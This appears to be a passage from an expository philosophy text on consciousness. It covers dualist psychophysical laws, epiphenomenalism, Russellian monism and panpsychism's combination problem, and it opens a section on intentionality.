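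There are also reasons to doubt that such laws exist. Robert Adams did not believe there is one natural ordering of all experiences, in which the taste of anise might come between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulfide. Schaffer says a dualist would need a compact description of experiences, a compact description of the physical states that go with them, and a compact rule linking the two. He thinks integrated information theory offers some hope for describing the physical states, but not for describing the experiences or finding the rule.

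Bennett also considers two forms the laws could take. She argues that one makes no progress on the hard problem and that the other replaces it with a different problem that is just as hard.

### What would a law of pain mention?

In 1959, long before Levine, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart doubted that a basic law could connect an experience to a configuration of billions of neurons. Schaffer develops this into what he calls the *problem of the physical correlate*. He argues that whatever a psychophysical law mentions on its physical side must meet two requirements:

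- It must be natural enough for a basic law, so it cannot be a high-level property or a long list of very different alternatives.
- It must go with human experiences, since those are what dualists want to explain.

Schaffer thinks nothing meets both requirements. He supports the first with an example from quantum mechanics. John von Neumann's version of the theory gave measurement a special role in its basic laws, and many physicists and philosophers now reject this, partly because measurement is a high-level process. A law that quantum states collapse whenever someone's visual cortex becomes active would be even harder to take seriously.

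Multiple realizability, which Fodor used against reductive physicalists, is just as awkward for a dualist who wants a basic law about pain, because countless arrangements of particles amount to C-fibre firing, even among humans. The table gives some toy laws that Schaffer considers:

| Toy law | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Anything with firing C-fibres is in pain | C-fibre firing is a high-level property |
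| Anything in particle arrangement 1, or 2, or 3, and so on, is in pain | The list is enormous, and its members have little in common |
| Anything in arrangement 1 is in pain; anything in arrangement 2 is in pain; and so on | There are a vast number of basic laws, and it is a coincidence that they all produce pain |
| Anything with one unit of negative charge is in pain | This covers electrons, but not cooks |
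| Anything with a pyramidal Q-shape is in pain | A Q-shape is a complex, abstract property |

A dualist could reject the first requirement. Schaffer says that this would conflict with the scientific picture of basic laws. However, the requirement is a generalization from laws that have nothing to do with minds, and emergentists such as Broad already accepted basic laws about complex arrangements. But psychophysical laws would then be unlike any other basic laws we know, which would greatly weaken Chalmers's comparison with electric charge. Chalmers agrees that it would be odd for a basic law to link complex functional organization to experience.

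Another option is to start with particles and suppose that electrons have some very simple form of pain. A law assigning them this pain would be as simple as any in physics, but dualists would need further principles for how the pains of many electrons add up to the cook's. If these are basic laws, they must be stated in terms of huge, varied arrangements of electron pains, and the original problem returns. If they are grounding principles or identities, a physicalist can ask why such principles could connect electron pains to the cook's pain but could not connect neurons to it. Philip Goff has pointed out that we can conceive of a being with all our particles, and all their tiny experiences, that has no experience of its own, so explaining how these experiences combine is as hard as the original hard problem.

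Chalmers has tentatively explored a third option, on which physics is ultimately about information. A law linking information to experience would then link experience to something basic. Schaffer objects that the basic items in such a physics would be single bits, whereas a Q-shape is an abstract property that depends on the bits very indirectly. William Seager earlier compared functional laws of this kind to treating "being a telephone" as a fundamental feature of the world.

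The objection to Q-shapes is less decisive than the one to C-fibres. Schaffer and Michael Hicks have argued that basic laws can mention derivative properties if these are precisely defined and make the whole system of laws much better. Newton's second law, for example, mentions total force, which is the sum of the individual forces. Q-shapes have a mathematical definition, so a dualist can argue that basic laws may mention them too. But the dualist would first have to show that Q-shapes simplify the laws to a similar degree, which means solving the problem of the compact rule.

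### One law for every experience

Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, says the most daunting challenge for dualists is to find simple laws that lead from physical states to experiences. He begins with an idea that Pautz proposed but did not endorse. Every property has a *causal profile*, roughly what it disposes its owner to do. Under the proposed law, anything with a physical property also has an experience if the experience's causal profile is a subset of the physical property's. If, to oversimplify greatly, the causal profile of pain were just to cause wincing, the law would imply that anything in a physical state that causes wincing is in pain.

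This single law covers every experience without naming any brain state. It also guarantees organizational invariance, because systems with the same organization have physical states with the same relevant causal profiles. The law resembles Shoemaker and Wilson's account of realization, on which pain has some of the causal powers of C-fibre firing. But Saad takes pain to be a further property that a law of nature attaches to those powers, whereas for Shoemaker and Wilson being in pain is just having them.

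On Pautz's version, the wince has two sufficient causes, the firing and the pain. Saad's *delegatory dualism* avoids this overdetermination by adding a second law, under which a physical state "delegates" its causal work to any experience with a matching profile. Saad compares this to a major and a sergeant who both order their troops to advance. The major's order moves them, but the sergeant's would have done so if the major had kept quiet. In the same way, the pain causes the wince, but the firing would have caused it if there had been no pain.

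On this theory, pain has physical effects, so the stronger form of closure is false, but no experiment could detect this. The cook's neurons do exactly what someone who knew only the physical laws would predict. The evidence against mental forces therefore does not count against it, but Saad accepts that the theory makes the same predictions as physicalism and epiphenomenalism.

Saad does not try to settle which experiences have which causal profiles. If the feeling of a burn goes with wincing and running to the tap, and the taste of anise does not, a dualist has to say why. If each pairing is a separate basic fact, the long list Bennett objects to has only moved from the laws to the experiences. The law also implies that two experiences with the same profile always occur together. If the experiences of seeing red and seeing green had the same profile, anyone who had one would have both.

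Saad offers some toy laws that might help fill in the profiles. Under these laws, an experience causes whichever of its possible effects maximizes some quantity, such as integrated information or rationality. Saad earlier proposed a basic law that biases experiences towards effects they rationalize. Pain might then tend to send people to the tap because it gives them a good reason to go. Such a law could replace many separate pairings, but it would make rationality a basic feature of nature, and rationality is very unlike mass and charge.

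### Brute laws and brute identities

Physicalists who accept the explanatory gap also have connections they cannot explain, so Chalmers concludes that their theory would explain experience in much the same way as his.

A dualist has to say why two distinct properties always occur together, whereas an identity theorist can reply, with Papineau, that identities need no explanation. A long list of identities is also less of a problem, because we expect basic laws, but not identities, to be few and simple. Schaffer's own view, on which physical facts ground experiences, falls in between. It can accommodate C-fibre firing, since a grounding principle can connect high-level properties, but he admits that its basic principles might be as long and messy as the dualist's laws. He suggests that reductive physicalism may do better on this point.

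Dualists cannot easily avoid the comparison by changing the status of their laws. White makes the laws metaphysically necessary, but this does not make them fewer or simpler. David Bourget gives up the laws altogether. To show that this is possible, he describes a theory on which each physical property is randomly paired with an experience when it first appears in the universe and stays paired with it permanently. Schaffer asks what could keep the pairs together without laws.

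The long list of identities has its own drawback, since we cannot use it to determine whether Levine's hydraulic aliens are in pain. If we knew the causal profile of pain and could be sure that a simple psychophysical law such as Saad's was true, we could use the law to determine whether octopuses, aliens and silicon copies of the cook are in pain.

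## Could experience have no effects at all?

Psychophysical laws might run in both directions, or only from brain states to experiences. A property dualist who accepts the stronger form of causal closure, on which physical effects have only physical causes, has to choose one-way laws. The movement of the cook's hand is a physical effect, and for the dualist the pain is not physical, so the pain did not help to move the hand. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, the brain produced both the pain and the movement.

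The weaker form of closure leads to nearly the same conclusion. Chalmers argues for this in *The Conscious Mind* by imagining our world with every experience removed and every physical fact unchanged. If the physical world is closed, everything that happens in the imagined world still has a sufficient cause, including the zombie cook's movement to the tap. The same causes operate in our world, so the pain seems to add nothing. Someone could reply that causation is only regular succession, and that withdrawal regularly follows pain. But the hair colours of identical twins match just as regularly, and neither twin's hair causes the other's.

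Chalmers accepts that experience is *explanatorily irrelevant*, meaning that we could explain everything the cook does in terms that neither mention experience nor imply that there is any. He does not call his view epiphenomenalism, though, because he thinks philosophers understand causation too poorly to settle whether experience has effects.

### The whistle on the locomotive

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave the view its best-known image in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He suggested that an animal's consciousness is like a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. He noted that a frog without the front part of its brain still hops and swims, and croaks whenever someone strokes a certain part of its back.

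Huxley also described a former sergeant who sometimes fell into abnormal states in which he seemed not to notice most of his surroundings. In one of these states he wrote a letter while his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet. The last sheet held only his signature, but he went back to the top and "read" it through, moving his lips and making corrections where they would have belonged on the missing sheets.

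Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. He still concluded that people are "conscious automata", and that what we feel as an act of will is only a sign of the brain state that causes the movement. He thought this left us free in the only sense that matters, just as a greyhound off the leash is free to chase a hare because nothing stops it from doing what it wants.

The cases of the frog and the sergeant show at most that complicated behaviour is possible without consciousness. They do not show that consciousness does nothing when it is present, just as a boat drifting with its motor off does not show that the motor does nothing when it is running.

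A century later, Jackson (1982) defended a more modest version in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, claiming only that qualia, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, make no difference to the physical world. On this view, the cook's wish for cold water may well have sent the cook to the tap. Jackson left open whether qualia affect other mental states.

### Doesn't pain obviously do something?

Most people find it obvious that the hurtfulness of pain makes us pull away from hot things. Jackson replies that regular succession can look like causation when it isn't. In westerns, the image of a fist crossing the screen is regularly followed by the image of a head jerking back, but the first image doesn't cause the second. The film and the projector produce both. In the same way, one brain process could produce both the hurt and the withdrawal.

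The order of events sometimes supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), people who touch a hot stove pull the hand away before they feel any pain. So the pain can't have caused that movement, although it seems to. The pain may have caused the trip to the tap, which comes after it.

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found a similar mismatch in the 1980s. He asked people to make a movement whenever they felt like it and to note the time of the urge on a clock. A characteristic brain signal began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people conclude that the urge comes too late to start the movement. It could still help to carry the movement through, and Libet thought people could veto the movement. His result shows that we can be wrong about what our experiences do, but it doesn't show that they do nothing.

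We also can't refute the epiphenomenalist by pointing out that the cook would have stayed at the stove if the burn had not hurt. The epiphenomenalist can agree, because without the pain there would normally have been no C-fibre firing. Likewise, a storm might not have come if the barometer had not fallen. But we have independent knowledge of projectors and of air pressure. For the brain, the corresponding knowledge is the evidence for closure, which supports the same-laws claim much better than the stronger form of closure. Common sense about pain is a reason to accept only the weaker principle, the same-laws claim.

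Some critics add that if our feelings and decisions have no effects, our actions are not really ours. Baysan replies in *Rejecting Epiphobia* that an epiphenomenalist can still distinguish raising an arm from having someone else raise it, because different things happen in the brain.

### A by-product of evolution

If natural selection favours only what helps an animal survive and reproduce, it is hard to see how it could have favoured qualia that have no effects. Jackson replies that selection can also produce by-products of useful traits. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the coat's warmth helps it survive, and a coat warm enough for the Arctic was bound to be heavy. On the epiphenomenalist view, selection similarly favoured certain brain processes, and experience came with them because laws of nature link the two.

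This explains how experience could have evolved without being useful. It does not explain why harmful things such as burns feel bad and beneficial things such as food feel good, which looks like luck if feelings have no effects.

Jackson's critics also object that behaviour can be evidence of pain only if pain causes it, yet we judge that the cook is in pain partly from what the cook does. Jackson replies that a football result in *The Times* is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither paper copies the other. He reasons from one report back to the match, and from the match to the other report. We can reason in the same way from behaviour to the brain, and from the brain to pain. The second step is more doubtful than in the newspaper case, since each of us has observed the link between brain and pain only in ourselves. But an interactionist also has to generalize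 from one case.

### The zombie's books

Our knowledge of our own experience raises a harder problem. The philosopher David Armstrong argued that if something has no effects, we can never have good reason to believe that it exists. Epiphenomenalists hold that pain has no effects, so by this argument they seem to have no good reason to believe that pain exists.

Jackson leaves open whether qualia affect other mental states, but this does little to help the epiphenomenalist. If pain causes the cook's belief "I am in pain", and that belief makes the cook cry out, then pain has a physical effect. The epiphenomenalist must say either that the pain did not cause the belief or that the belief did not cause the cry.

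Chalmers develops the difficulty into what he calls the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. By a "judgment" he means the functional part of a belief, the state that disposes us to say and do what goes with believing something. The paradox arises from four claims, all of which he thinks are probably true:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts, by themselves, settle what judgments we make about consciousness.
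3. The physical facts, by themselves, do not settle whether we are conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that there is a physical explanation of why the cook judges that the burn hurts. The third implies that this explanation would be just as good if nothing hurt. Yet when we know something, the fact we know usually helps to explain why we believe it. For example, astronomers believe in planets partly because there are planets.

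Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin, who spends his days writing about the mysteries of consciousness. The twin argues with zombie materialists, who are right about his world, and pities his own imagined zombie twin for worrying so much about consciousness without having any. Physical processes explain every word Chalmers's twin writes, and the same processes produced Chalmers's book.

It would not be strange for a physical system to make such claims. Chalmers imagines an intelligent machine that can report what it perceives but has no access to its own circuits. If someone asked how it knew there was a red tricycle in front of it, it would probably answer that it simply saw one. If it could reflect on its own perception, it might wonder why red looks the way it does.

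A reductionist can take all this as a reason to deny that there is anything more to consciousness than the judgments. If we can explain why people believe in UFOs without assuming that UFOs exist, we lose our reason to believe in UFOs. Chalmers calls the parallel argument about consciousness the most powerful one on the reductive side. He answers that people suppose there are UFOs in order to explain lights in the sky, whereas pain is itself one of the things that need explaining, not something we suppose exists in order to explain behaviour. But this answer assumes that the epiphenomenalist knows about pain independently of its effects.

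### How could we know?

One reply is that we can know about something without a causal link to it. Lycan, himself a lifelong materialist, makes this point against Armstrong in *Giving Dualism its Due* (2009). For instance, we know some things about the future, even though future events do not cause our present beliefs.

The philosopher William Robinson gives a more detailed version of this reply. Suppose interactionism is true, and the cook's pain causes a brain event, which causes a second one that makes the cook say "that hurts". Nothing in the second brain event shows how it came about. Robinson thinks it is a sign of pain because it would not have occurred unless the pain had just occurred. That is equally true if the C-fibre firing caused both the pain and the brain events that led to the words.

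Chalmers thinks that neither a reliable connection nor a causal one gives us the kind of knowledge we have of experience. Any such connection might have failed, so if the cook's knowledge of the pain depended only on a connection, the cook could not rule out that it had failed and that there was no pain. Chalmers says that we can rule this out, because our experiences are part of our evidence. Having the pain justifies the belief that one is in pain. The zombie makes the same judgment but lacks this evidence. One objection is that the cook would have made the judgment even without the pain, but Chalmers does not think this undermines the cook's justification.

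This is too quick, because evidence usually has to be the reason for a belief in order to justify it. If a detective has a signed confession in a drawer but picks a suspect by tossing a coin, the confession does not justify the accusation, even if the accusation is correct. It is natural to suppose that evidence must help to produce a belief in order to be the reason for it. Chalmers therefore needs to explain how pain can be the cook's reason without helping to produce the cook's belief.

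### The experience inside the belief

Chalmers proposes that an experience can be part of the belief about it. Some physicalists say the same about phenomenal concepts, which Papineau compares to quotation marks, but Chalmers uses the idea for a different purpose. If the cook's pain is part of the thought "it feels like *this*", the pain can be connected with the thought without causing it. The zombie's thought has no such part, so the zombie does not have the same belief.

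Chalmers supports this with a variation on Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. In his version, Mary has a physical duplicate who sees green where Mary sees red when they leave their rooms. The two learn different things about how ripe tomatoes look, although their brains are exactly alike, so their experiences must contribute something to what they believe.

People can still be wrong about their experiences on this account. Someone who is distracted may apply a concept formed from one experience to a different one, and mistake intense cold for a burn. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a belief is always justified when the experience it is about also supplies the concept. This makes the account strongest for what the cook notices while the burn hurts. More general beliefs, such as that other people feel pain or that consciousness is mysterious, need further support.

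The next morning the pain is gone, so it can't be part of the cook's memory of it. Chalmers says that yesterday's brain state caused today's, and that yesterday's belief was justified because the cook was directly acquainted with the pain. If someone insists that we can remember only what affected us, he is willing to say that we "pseudo-remember" our experiences.

But if epiphenomenalism is true, only the physical state leaves a memory trace, and a zombie would have the same trace. The philosopher Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that this leaves epiphenomenalists without evidence for the laws they believe link physical states to experiences. Even if we always know what we are feeling now, we learn that C-fibre firing goes with pain only by relying on memories of past pains, and we would have the same memory traces if those pains had never occurred.

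Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like asking someone to prove that they are not a brain in a vat, which nobody expects physicists to do before they study tables. The comparison is fair as far as certainty goes. But tables are part of our best explanation of why we seem to see them, whereas the pain is not part of an epiphenomenalist's best explanation of why the cook seems to remember it. Chalmers also can't appeal here to the certainty he demanded earlier, because for past experience he has only the kind of reliable connection that he thought was too weak for present experience.

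When the cook says "that hurts", the sound is a physical event, and the pain can't affect it by being part of a belief. Chalmers admits it remains puzzling that consciousness should be irrelevant to the sounds we make when we talk about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives one explanation of why such reports are nevertheless usually right. Children learn the word "red" while looking at red things, so the brain events that red things cause come to trigger the word. The same brain events also cause the experience of red, so the word and the experience normally occur together. This explanation works for simple reports, but less well for philosophical claims, such as that no physical account could explain the look of red, because nobody learns to make those by matching words to samples. If epiphenomenalism is true, Chalmers's experience may be among his reasons for making that claim, but it did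 not cause him to write it.

### Who else has this problem?

Interactionism does not obviously remove the paradox. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that experience occurs in non-physical units called "psychons", which affect the brain. Chalmers points out that we could describe everything psychons do to neurons, and to one another, without mentioning experience. We can therefore imagine psychons that have the same effects but no experience.

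Physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable must also accept an explanation of the cook's words that does not imply that anything hurts. But if the pain is a physical state, or is realized by one, it can still cause the words, even though we can't see from the physical explanation that it is painful. Interactionists can also say that the pain caused the words. Only epiphenomenalists must both accept such an explanation and deny that the pain caused the words.

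### An idle ingredient

Even someone who finds these replies adequate may ask why anyone should believe in properties that do nothing. Papineau appeals to simplicity, since a view that unifies mind and brain has fewer basic ingredients than one on which brain states produce experiences that have no effects. Lycan agrees that simplicity favours materialism, but says it should decide between theories only when almost everything else is equal. Dualists think the difference between pain and nerve firing is a reason to deny that almost everything else is equal.

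Jackson accepted that epiphenomenal qualia explain nothing and that we cannot understand how they fit into the world. He attributed this to our own limits, since evolution equipped us to understand what matters to survival, which qualia do not affect. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor whose sciences work well for their surroundings but leave out much of what we know. This is a good reason not to expect to understand everything, but the same reasoning could defend any mysterious addition to the world equally well. In his later *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson himself holds that, despite appearances, someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce the redness of red in our world.

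In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue on scientific grounds that anything a theory of consciousness introduces should help to explain how a system behaves, and that we can apply this requirement before running any experiments. They also question the argument from closure. Physics describes how one state follows another, but it does not identify which parts of a state are causes, so the claim that only physical states are causes is an extra assumption.

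In Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's own model, a system as a whole follows one set of laws, its parts follow another, and the whole causally constrains the parts. If we describe only how the system's states change, and not what causes the changes, the system still obeys physical laws without exception. This gives dualists a reason to accept the same-laws claim and reject the stronger form of closure. But Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on qualia, and in their model it is the system's organization that has the effects, which a zombie's organization would have too. An epiphenomenalist could accept the whole model and add that such a system also produces experiences, which have no effects.

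## Could experience be the intrinsic nature of matter?

Epiphenomenalists deny that pain has physical effects because physical causes already seem to fully explain the cook's movement. Russellian monists agree that a physicist could in principle describe everything the cook's particles do without mentioning pain. But they think this description would leave out what the particles are in themselves, and that this includes experience.

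### What has the mass?

Having mass means resisting acceleration and attracting other things by gravity. Having charge means attracting particles of opposite charge and repelling those of the same charge. Mørch points out that both are ways of behaving, and that Leibniz thought the same of size, since taking up space is only keeping other things out. In a 1959 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, Bertrand Russell concluded that we get "certain equations" from physics for how things change, but do not learn what changes.

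A ball tends to roll when pushed because it is round. Russellian monists think that something must likewise underlie an electron's tendencies, and philosophers call a property that would do this a *quiddity*. Shape can't be a quiddity, because a ball's roundness consists in how its parts are arranged, which is more structure. Stubenberg (2016), in *Notes to Neutral Monism*, quotes Chalmers's point that physics describes the "mass role" but not the property that plays it.

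Mørch sets out the argument from here to experience roughly as follows:

1. Physical properties are all structural, meaning that they concern what things do and how they are related.
2. Something with an intrinsic nature must have this structure, much as software needs hardware to run on.
3. Experience is the only intrinsic nature we know. We know what a pain is like, apart from what it does.
4. We should not suppose that there are unknown kinds of property when a known kind would do.
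5. So the intrinsic nature of matter is experience, or something from which experience is built.

The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a similar argument in 1928. We learn about the brain, as about everything else, only through the "pointer readings" of instruments. But each of us also knows one brain from the inside, and we find consciousness behind its readings. Eddington expected whatever lies behind other readings to be continuous with consciousness.

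The argument is weakest where it generalizes from brains to all other matter, because a single example from such an unusual object provides little evidence about electrons. David Lewis and Rae Langton accepted that matter has an intrinsic nature but concluded that we cannot know what it is.

### Tiny experiences, or their ingredients

On the panpsychist form of the view, the intrinsic nature of matter is experience, so there is something it is like to be an electron, though presumably something extremely simple. Most panpsychists think that the experiences of a brain's particles somehow combine, while those of a rock's particles stay separate, so the rock itself is not conscious.

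Other Russellian monists find conscious electrons too hard to believe and say that the intrinsic nature of matter is *protophenomenal*. There is nothing it is like to have a single protophenomenal property, but many of them in the right arrangement make up an experience. Since a physicalist could say the same about the properties of neurons, Chalmers also requires that protophenomenal properties not be structural, and that anyone who knew all the truths about them and their arrangement could deduce what we feel.

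This form is easier to believe but harder to support, because the argument above relied on our familiarity with experience, and nobody is familiar with protophenomenal properties. *Panqualityists* try to fix this by saying that the properties are qualities, such as redness, that nobody is experiencing, but critics doubt that we can conceive of unexperienced qualities. Philip Goff and Galen Strawson also argue that Mary could learn all the protophenomenal truths in her black-and-white room and still not know what red looks like. Torin Alter replies that the colourless language of science may be unable to express some of those truths. We know too little about protophenomenal properties to say whether he is right.

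### Pain among the physical causes

Russellian monists claim that their view gives the cook's pain a part in the trip to the tap without changing any law of physics:

1. The firing of the cook's C-fibres causes the movement, by ordinary physical laws.
2. These laws describe only how the particles involved affect one another.
3. The particles can affect one another only because they have an intrinsic nature, which is experiential or protophenomenal.
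4. In the right arrangement, these natures make up the cook's pain.
5. So the cause that a physicist describes from the outside is, in its intrinsic nature, the pain.

Mørch distinguishes two readings of causal closure to show that this is compatible with the evidence for it. On the narrow reading, every physical effect has a cause with only physical properties. Russellian monists reject this because they think anything with structure must also have an intrinsic nature. On the broad reading, every physical effect has a sufficient cause whose *structure* is entirely physical. Mørch thinks the scientific evidence supports only the broad reading, which is close to the same-laws claim. Interactionists have to reject even the broad reading, since their psychophysical laws add causal relations that physics does not contain.

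This view answers the zombie argument by distinguishing two kinds of duplicate. A creature whose particles did everything ours do, but had a different intrinsic nature or none, might well feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *structural* zombie. A duplicate that also had our particles' intrinsic nature would feel what we feel. On this view, people who think they can imagine an exact duplicate without experience are really imagining a structural zombie. Similarly, Mary's lessons covered only structure, so what she learns on seeing red may be a truth about the intrinsic nature of brain events.

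Howell (2014) doubts that experience gets a real causal role this way. Suppose one quiddity underlies negative charge in our world, but a different one could have done so. Electrons would then have behaved exactly the same way, so the actual quiddity seems to be "just along for the causal ride". Coleman and Alter (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, argue that Russellian monists can answer him. One reply is that causes don't have to produce their effects in every possible world. Striking a match lights it in our world, even though it might do nothing under other laws of nature.

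### A wooden table and an iron one

Russellian monists do not change the equations of physics, so they face the second half of Carroll's dilemma, that a mental property explains nothing if it changes no behaviour. Carroll's *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* compares two worlds that obey the same equations. One contains only physical stuff, and the other consists fundamentally of consciousness. In both, people fall in love, write songs and say "I have conscious experiences", and the same arrangement of particles causes them to say it. Carroll concludes that consciousness explains none of this behaviour, and that what people say about their experiences is no evidence about which world we live in.

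In a discussion with Carroll, Goff replied that consciousness still explains what happens within the second world, because that world consists of it. He compared consciousness to the hardware that runs a program. Carroll answered with two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron does hold up its cup, but it gives us no better explanation than the wood of why cups on tables don't fall.

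Carroll's example partly helps Goff, since a cup with no table under it would fall. Russellian monists think that a world of pure structure would be like a cup with no table, so Carroll's purely physical world would need some intrinsic nature too. But the example gives us no reason to think that the table is iron. Nothing in our behaviour could show that the intrinsic nature of matter is experience, so Russellian monists have to rely on the fact that burns hurt. Carroll will say that a zombie would cite the same fact. Russellian monists can give the answer that Chalmers gives on behalf of epiphenomenalists, that the pain itself is part of our evidence.

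*Ontic structural realists* deny that matter needs an intrinsic nature, because they hold that the physical world consists only of relations. When critics ask how such a world would differ from a mathematical object with the same structure, they usually answer that physical relations are causal.

### Pain as a power

Mørch uses that answer to argue for her *phenomenal powers view*, on which the cook tries to get away from the pain because of how it feels. She argues that we seem to experience causal power in our own agency and motivation, whereas David Hume thought that we only ever observe one event regularly following another. If the power we experience in ourselves is the only kind we understand, structural realists who appeal to causation must either leave it mysterious or accept that it is something like experience.

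This gives Russellian monists a better reply to Howell and Carroll. If pain makes people avoid it by its nature, a pleasant feeling could not have played the same role, so it does matter what the table is made of. The view would also explain why burns feel bad, which epiphenomenalists struggle to explain.

Hume's followers can say that we don't observe power in the mind either, only a pain and then an attempt to stop it. We also sometimes misjudge what our experiences do, as when we think pain made us pull away from a hot stove when a reflex did. Even if we do experience power, we experience the effect of a whole person's pain on that person. This tells us little about why two electrons repel each other unless we know how the experiences of particles make up ours.

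### Twelve men and a sentence

In 1890 the psychologist and philosopher William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James thought the same was true of feelings. A hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred feelings, and a feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a 101st, "a totally new fact". This is the *combination problem*, which many philosophers regard as the most serious objection to Russellian monism.

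Goff points out that we can conceive of a world where particles have experiences but we don't, which is a version of the zombie argument directed against panpsychism. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, notes that panpsychists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable can't easily deny that such a world is possible if it is conceivable. They have to show that it is not conceivable, which means explaining how the particles' experiences combine to form ours.

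Panpsychists also have to explain why we experience such a huge range of colours, sounds and tastes. Physicists recognize only a few basic properties, so there should be only a few basic qualities of experience. Our experiences also have a different structure from our brains. A patch of red can look perfectly smooth, while the brain activity behind it involves vast numbers of separate particles. Derk Pereboom, borrowing an idea from Leibniz, suggests that introspection may miss the parts of an experience. For example, a taste that seems simple may be a mixture of sweet, sour and salty. This may explain why the red looks smooth, but it doesn't explain how the parts form a whole.

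Goff proposes *phenomenal bonding*. Physicists describe relations as well as properties, so relations may have an intrinsic nature too. Perhaps the nature of some physical relation is to combine two experiences into one joint experience. This relation would have to join the particles in the cook's brain without extending beyond it, and no basic physical relation seems to do this. If the relation is distance in space, any group of particles would have a mind, including half a rock together with some of the air around it. If bonded experiences all join up with one another, the whole universe may be a single subject.

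*Cosmopsychists* say instead that the universe as a whole has the basic experience, and that our experiences are parts or aspects of it. They must explain how one mind can contain many separate ones, which Chalmers thinks is just as hard as explaining how tiny subjects combine into one. Panqualityists have no tiny subjects to combine, but they have to explain how qualities that nobody is aware of become qualities that somebody is aware of. Sam Coleman explains awareness by its function, which invites the familiar objection that something could perform the function without feeling anything.

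### When a new subject emerges

All these proposals are *constitutive*, meaning that the cook's pain is nothing over and above simpler experiences or qualities, as a wall is nothing over and above its bricks. For cosmopsychists, the pain is instead nothing over and above part of a larger experience. Goff argues against such views in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*.

The main alternative is emergent panpsychism, on which the particles' experiences cause a further experience instead of combining to form it. This avoids James's problem. But the particles' experiences already underlie all the physical structure in the cook's brain, which leaves none for the new pain to underlie. The pain must therefore have no physical effects, duplicate effects the particles already have, or move particles in ways that physics does not predict. Emergentists about the mind face the same choice. Emergent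 panpsychists also need basic laws linking the particles' experiences to the cook's, and these are as unexplained as a dualist's psychophysical laws.

These panpsychists still have the advantage of deriving experience from other experience. Strawson argues that experience could not arise from wholly non-experiential matter, because the connection would be unintelligible "even to God". But Chalmers says that anyone who, like him, adopted panpsychism to avoid the problem of mental causation has lost much of the reason for it.

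William Seager and Mørch try to avoid this outcome with *fusion*. When particles come together in the right way, their experiences merge, as small drops of water merge into a large one, and no longer exist separately. The cook's pain then takes over the causal role that the separate experiences had. But the particles in a brain don't seem to disappear into a larger whole. Mørch suggests that integrated information theory could help, because it implies that a system is conscious only if its integrated information (Φ) is higher than that of any overlapping system. A brain's experience could then replace the experiences of its parts without changing how the parts behave.

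One problem, which Chalmers points out for similar views, is that two systems that are exactly alike could differ in whether they are conscious, because one belongs to a larger system. Fusion is also hard to reconcile with the phenomenal powers view. If an electron's behaviour depends on what its experience is like, then an electron whose experience has merged into the cook's pain should arguably behave differently from one in a rock.

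### Physicalism, dualism or neither?

This question is partly about words. "Mass" could refer to whatever has the tendencies that physicists describe, or only to the tendencies. On the first reading, the intrinsic nature of matter is physical and Russellian monism is a kind of materialism, while on the second, matter has two basic kinds of property, which sounds like dualism. Chalmers says the view arguably fits "the letter of materialism" while sharing "the spirit of antimaterialism". He also thinks Russellian monists who call zombies inconceivable, impossible or possible differ only in what they mean by a physical duplicate. On Mørch's definition of the physical, neither form of the view is physicalist.

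Panpsychists say that experience is one of the basic ingredients of the world, and believers in protophenomenal properties say that it is not. This disagreement is more than verbal, and on this basis Amy Kind argues that Russellian monism leaves the dispute between dualists and physicalists unresolved. Alter and Coleman reply that the view was only meant to provide a better framework for that dispute, not to settle it.

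Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, attribute some of the recent interest in the view to its having a physicalist version. Defenders of that version need an intrinsic nature that is genuinely physical. One candidate is solidity in John Locke's sense, which is whatever in a body keeps other bodies out. Another is causal power, if we think of a power as more than a tendency. But Mary could apparently learn all about solidity and non-mental powers in her black-and-white room and still not know what red looks like.

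## How can a thought be about something?

The cook's belief that the pan was hot is about the pan. Philosophers who work on the hard problem of consciousness usually assume that physicalists can explain this aboutness, or intentionality, more easily than they can explain pain. A belief seems to be a state with certain causes and effects, so even a zombie cook could apparently have one. *The Other Explanatory Gap* calls this assumption a mistake. There are at least four arguments against it, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest.

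### Looking for an honest man

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon has an object and that no physical phenomenon does. When we love, we love something, and when we judge, we affirm or deny something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he was puzzled that thoughts can be about things that don't exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano wrote in 1911 that thinking of something might be better called "quasi-relational", because only the thinker has to exist.

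Philosophers often cite Brentano as an opponent of materialism, although *Brentano's Thesis* (1996) argues that he never held materialism to be false. The anti-materialist reading owes much to Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, who in 1957 turned Brentano's claim into one about language. Chisholm called a simple sentence intentional if it has any of these marks:

- It mentions something, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not have sat in his tub without a tub.
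- It contains a clause, and neither asserting nor denying the sentence settles whether that clause is true. James can believe that India has tigers whether or not it does.
- Replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can make it false. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

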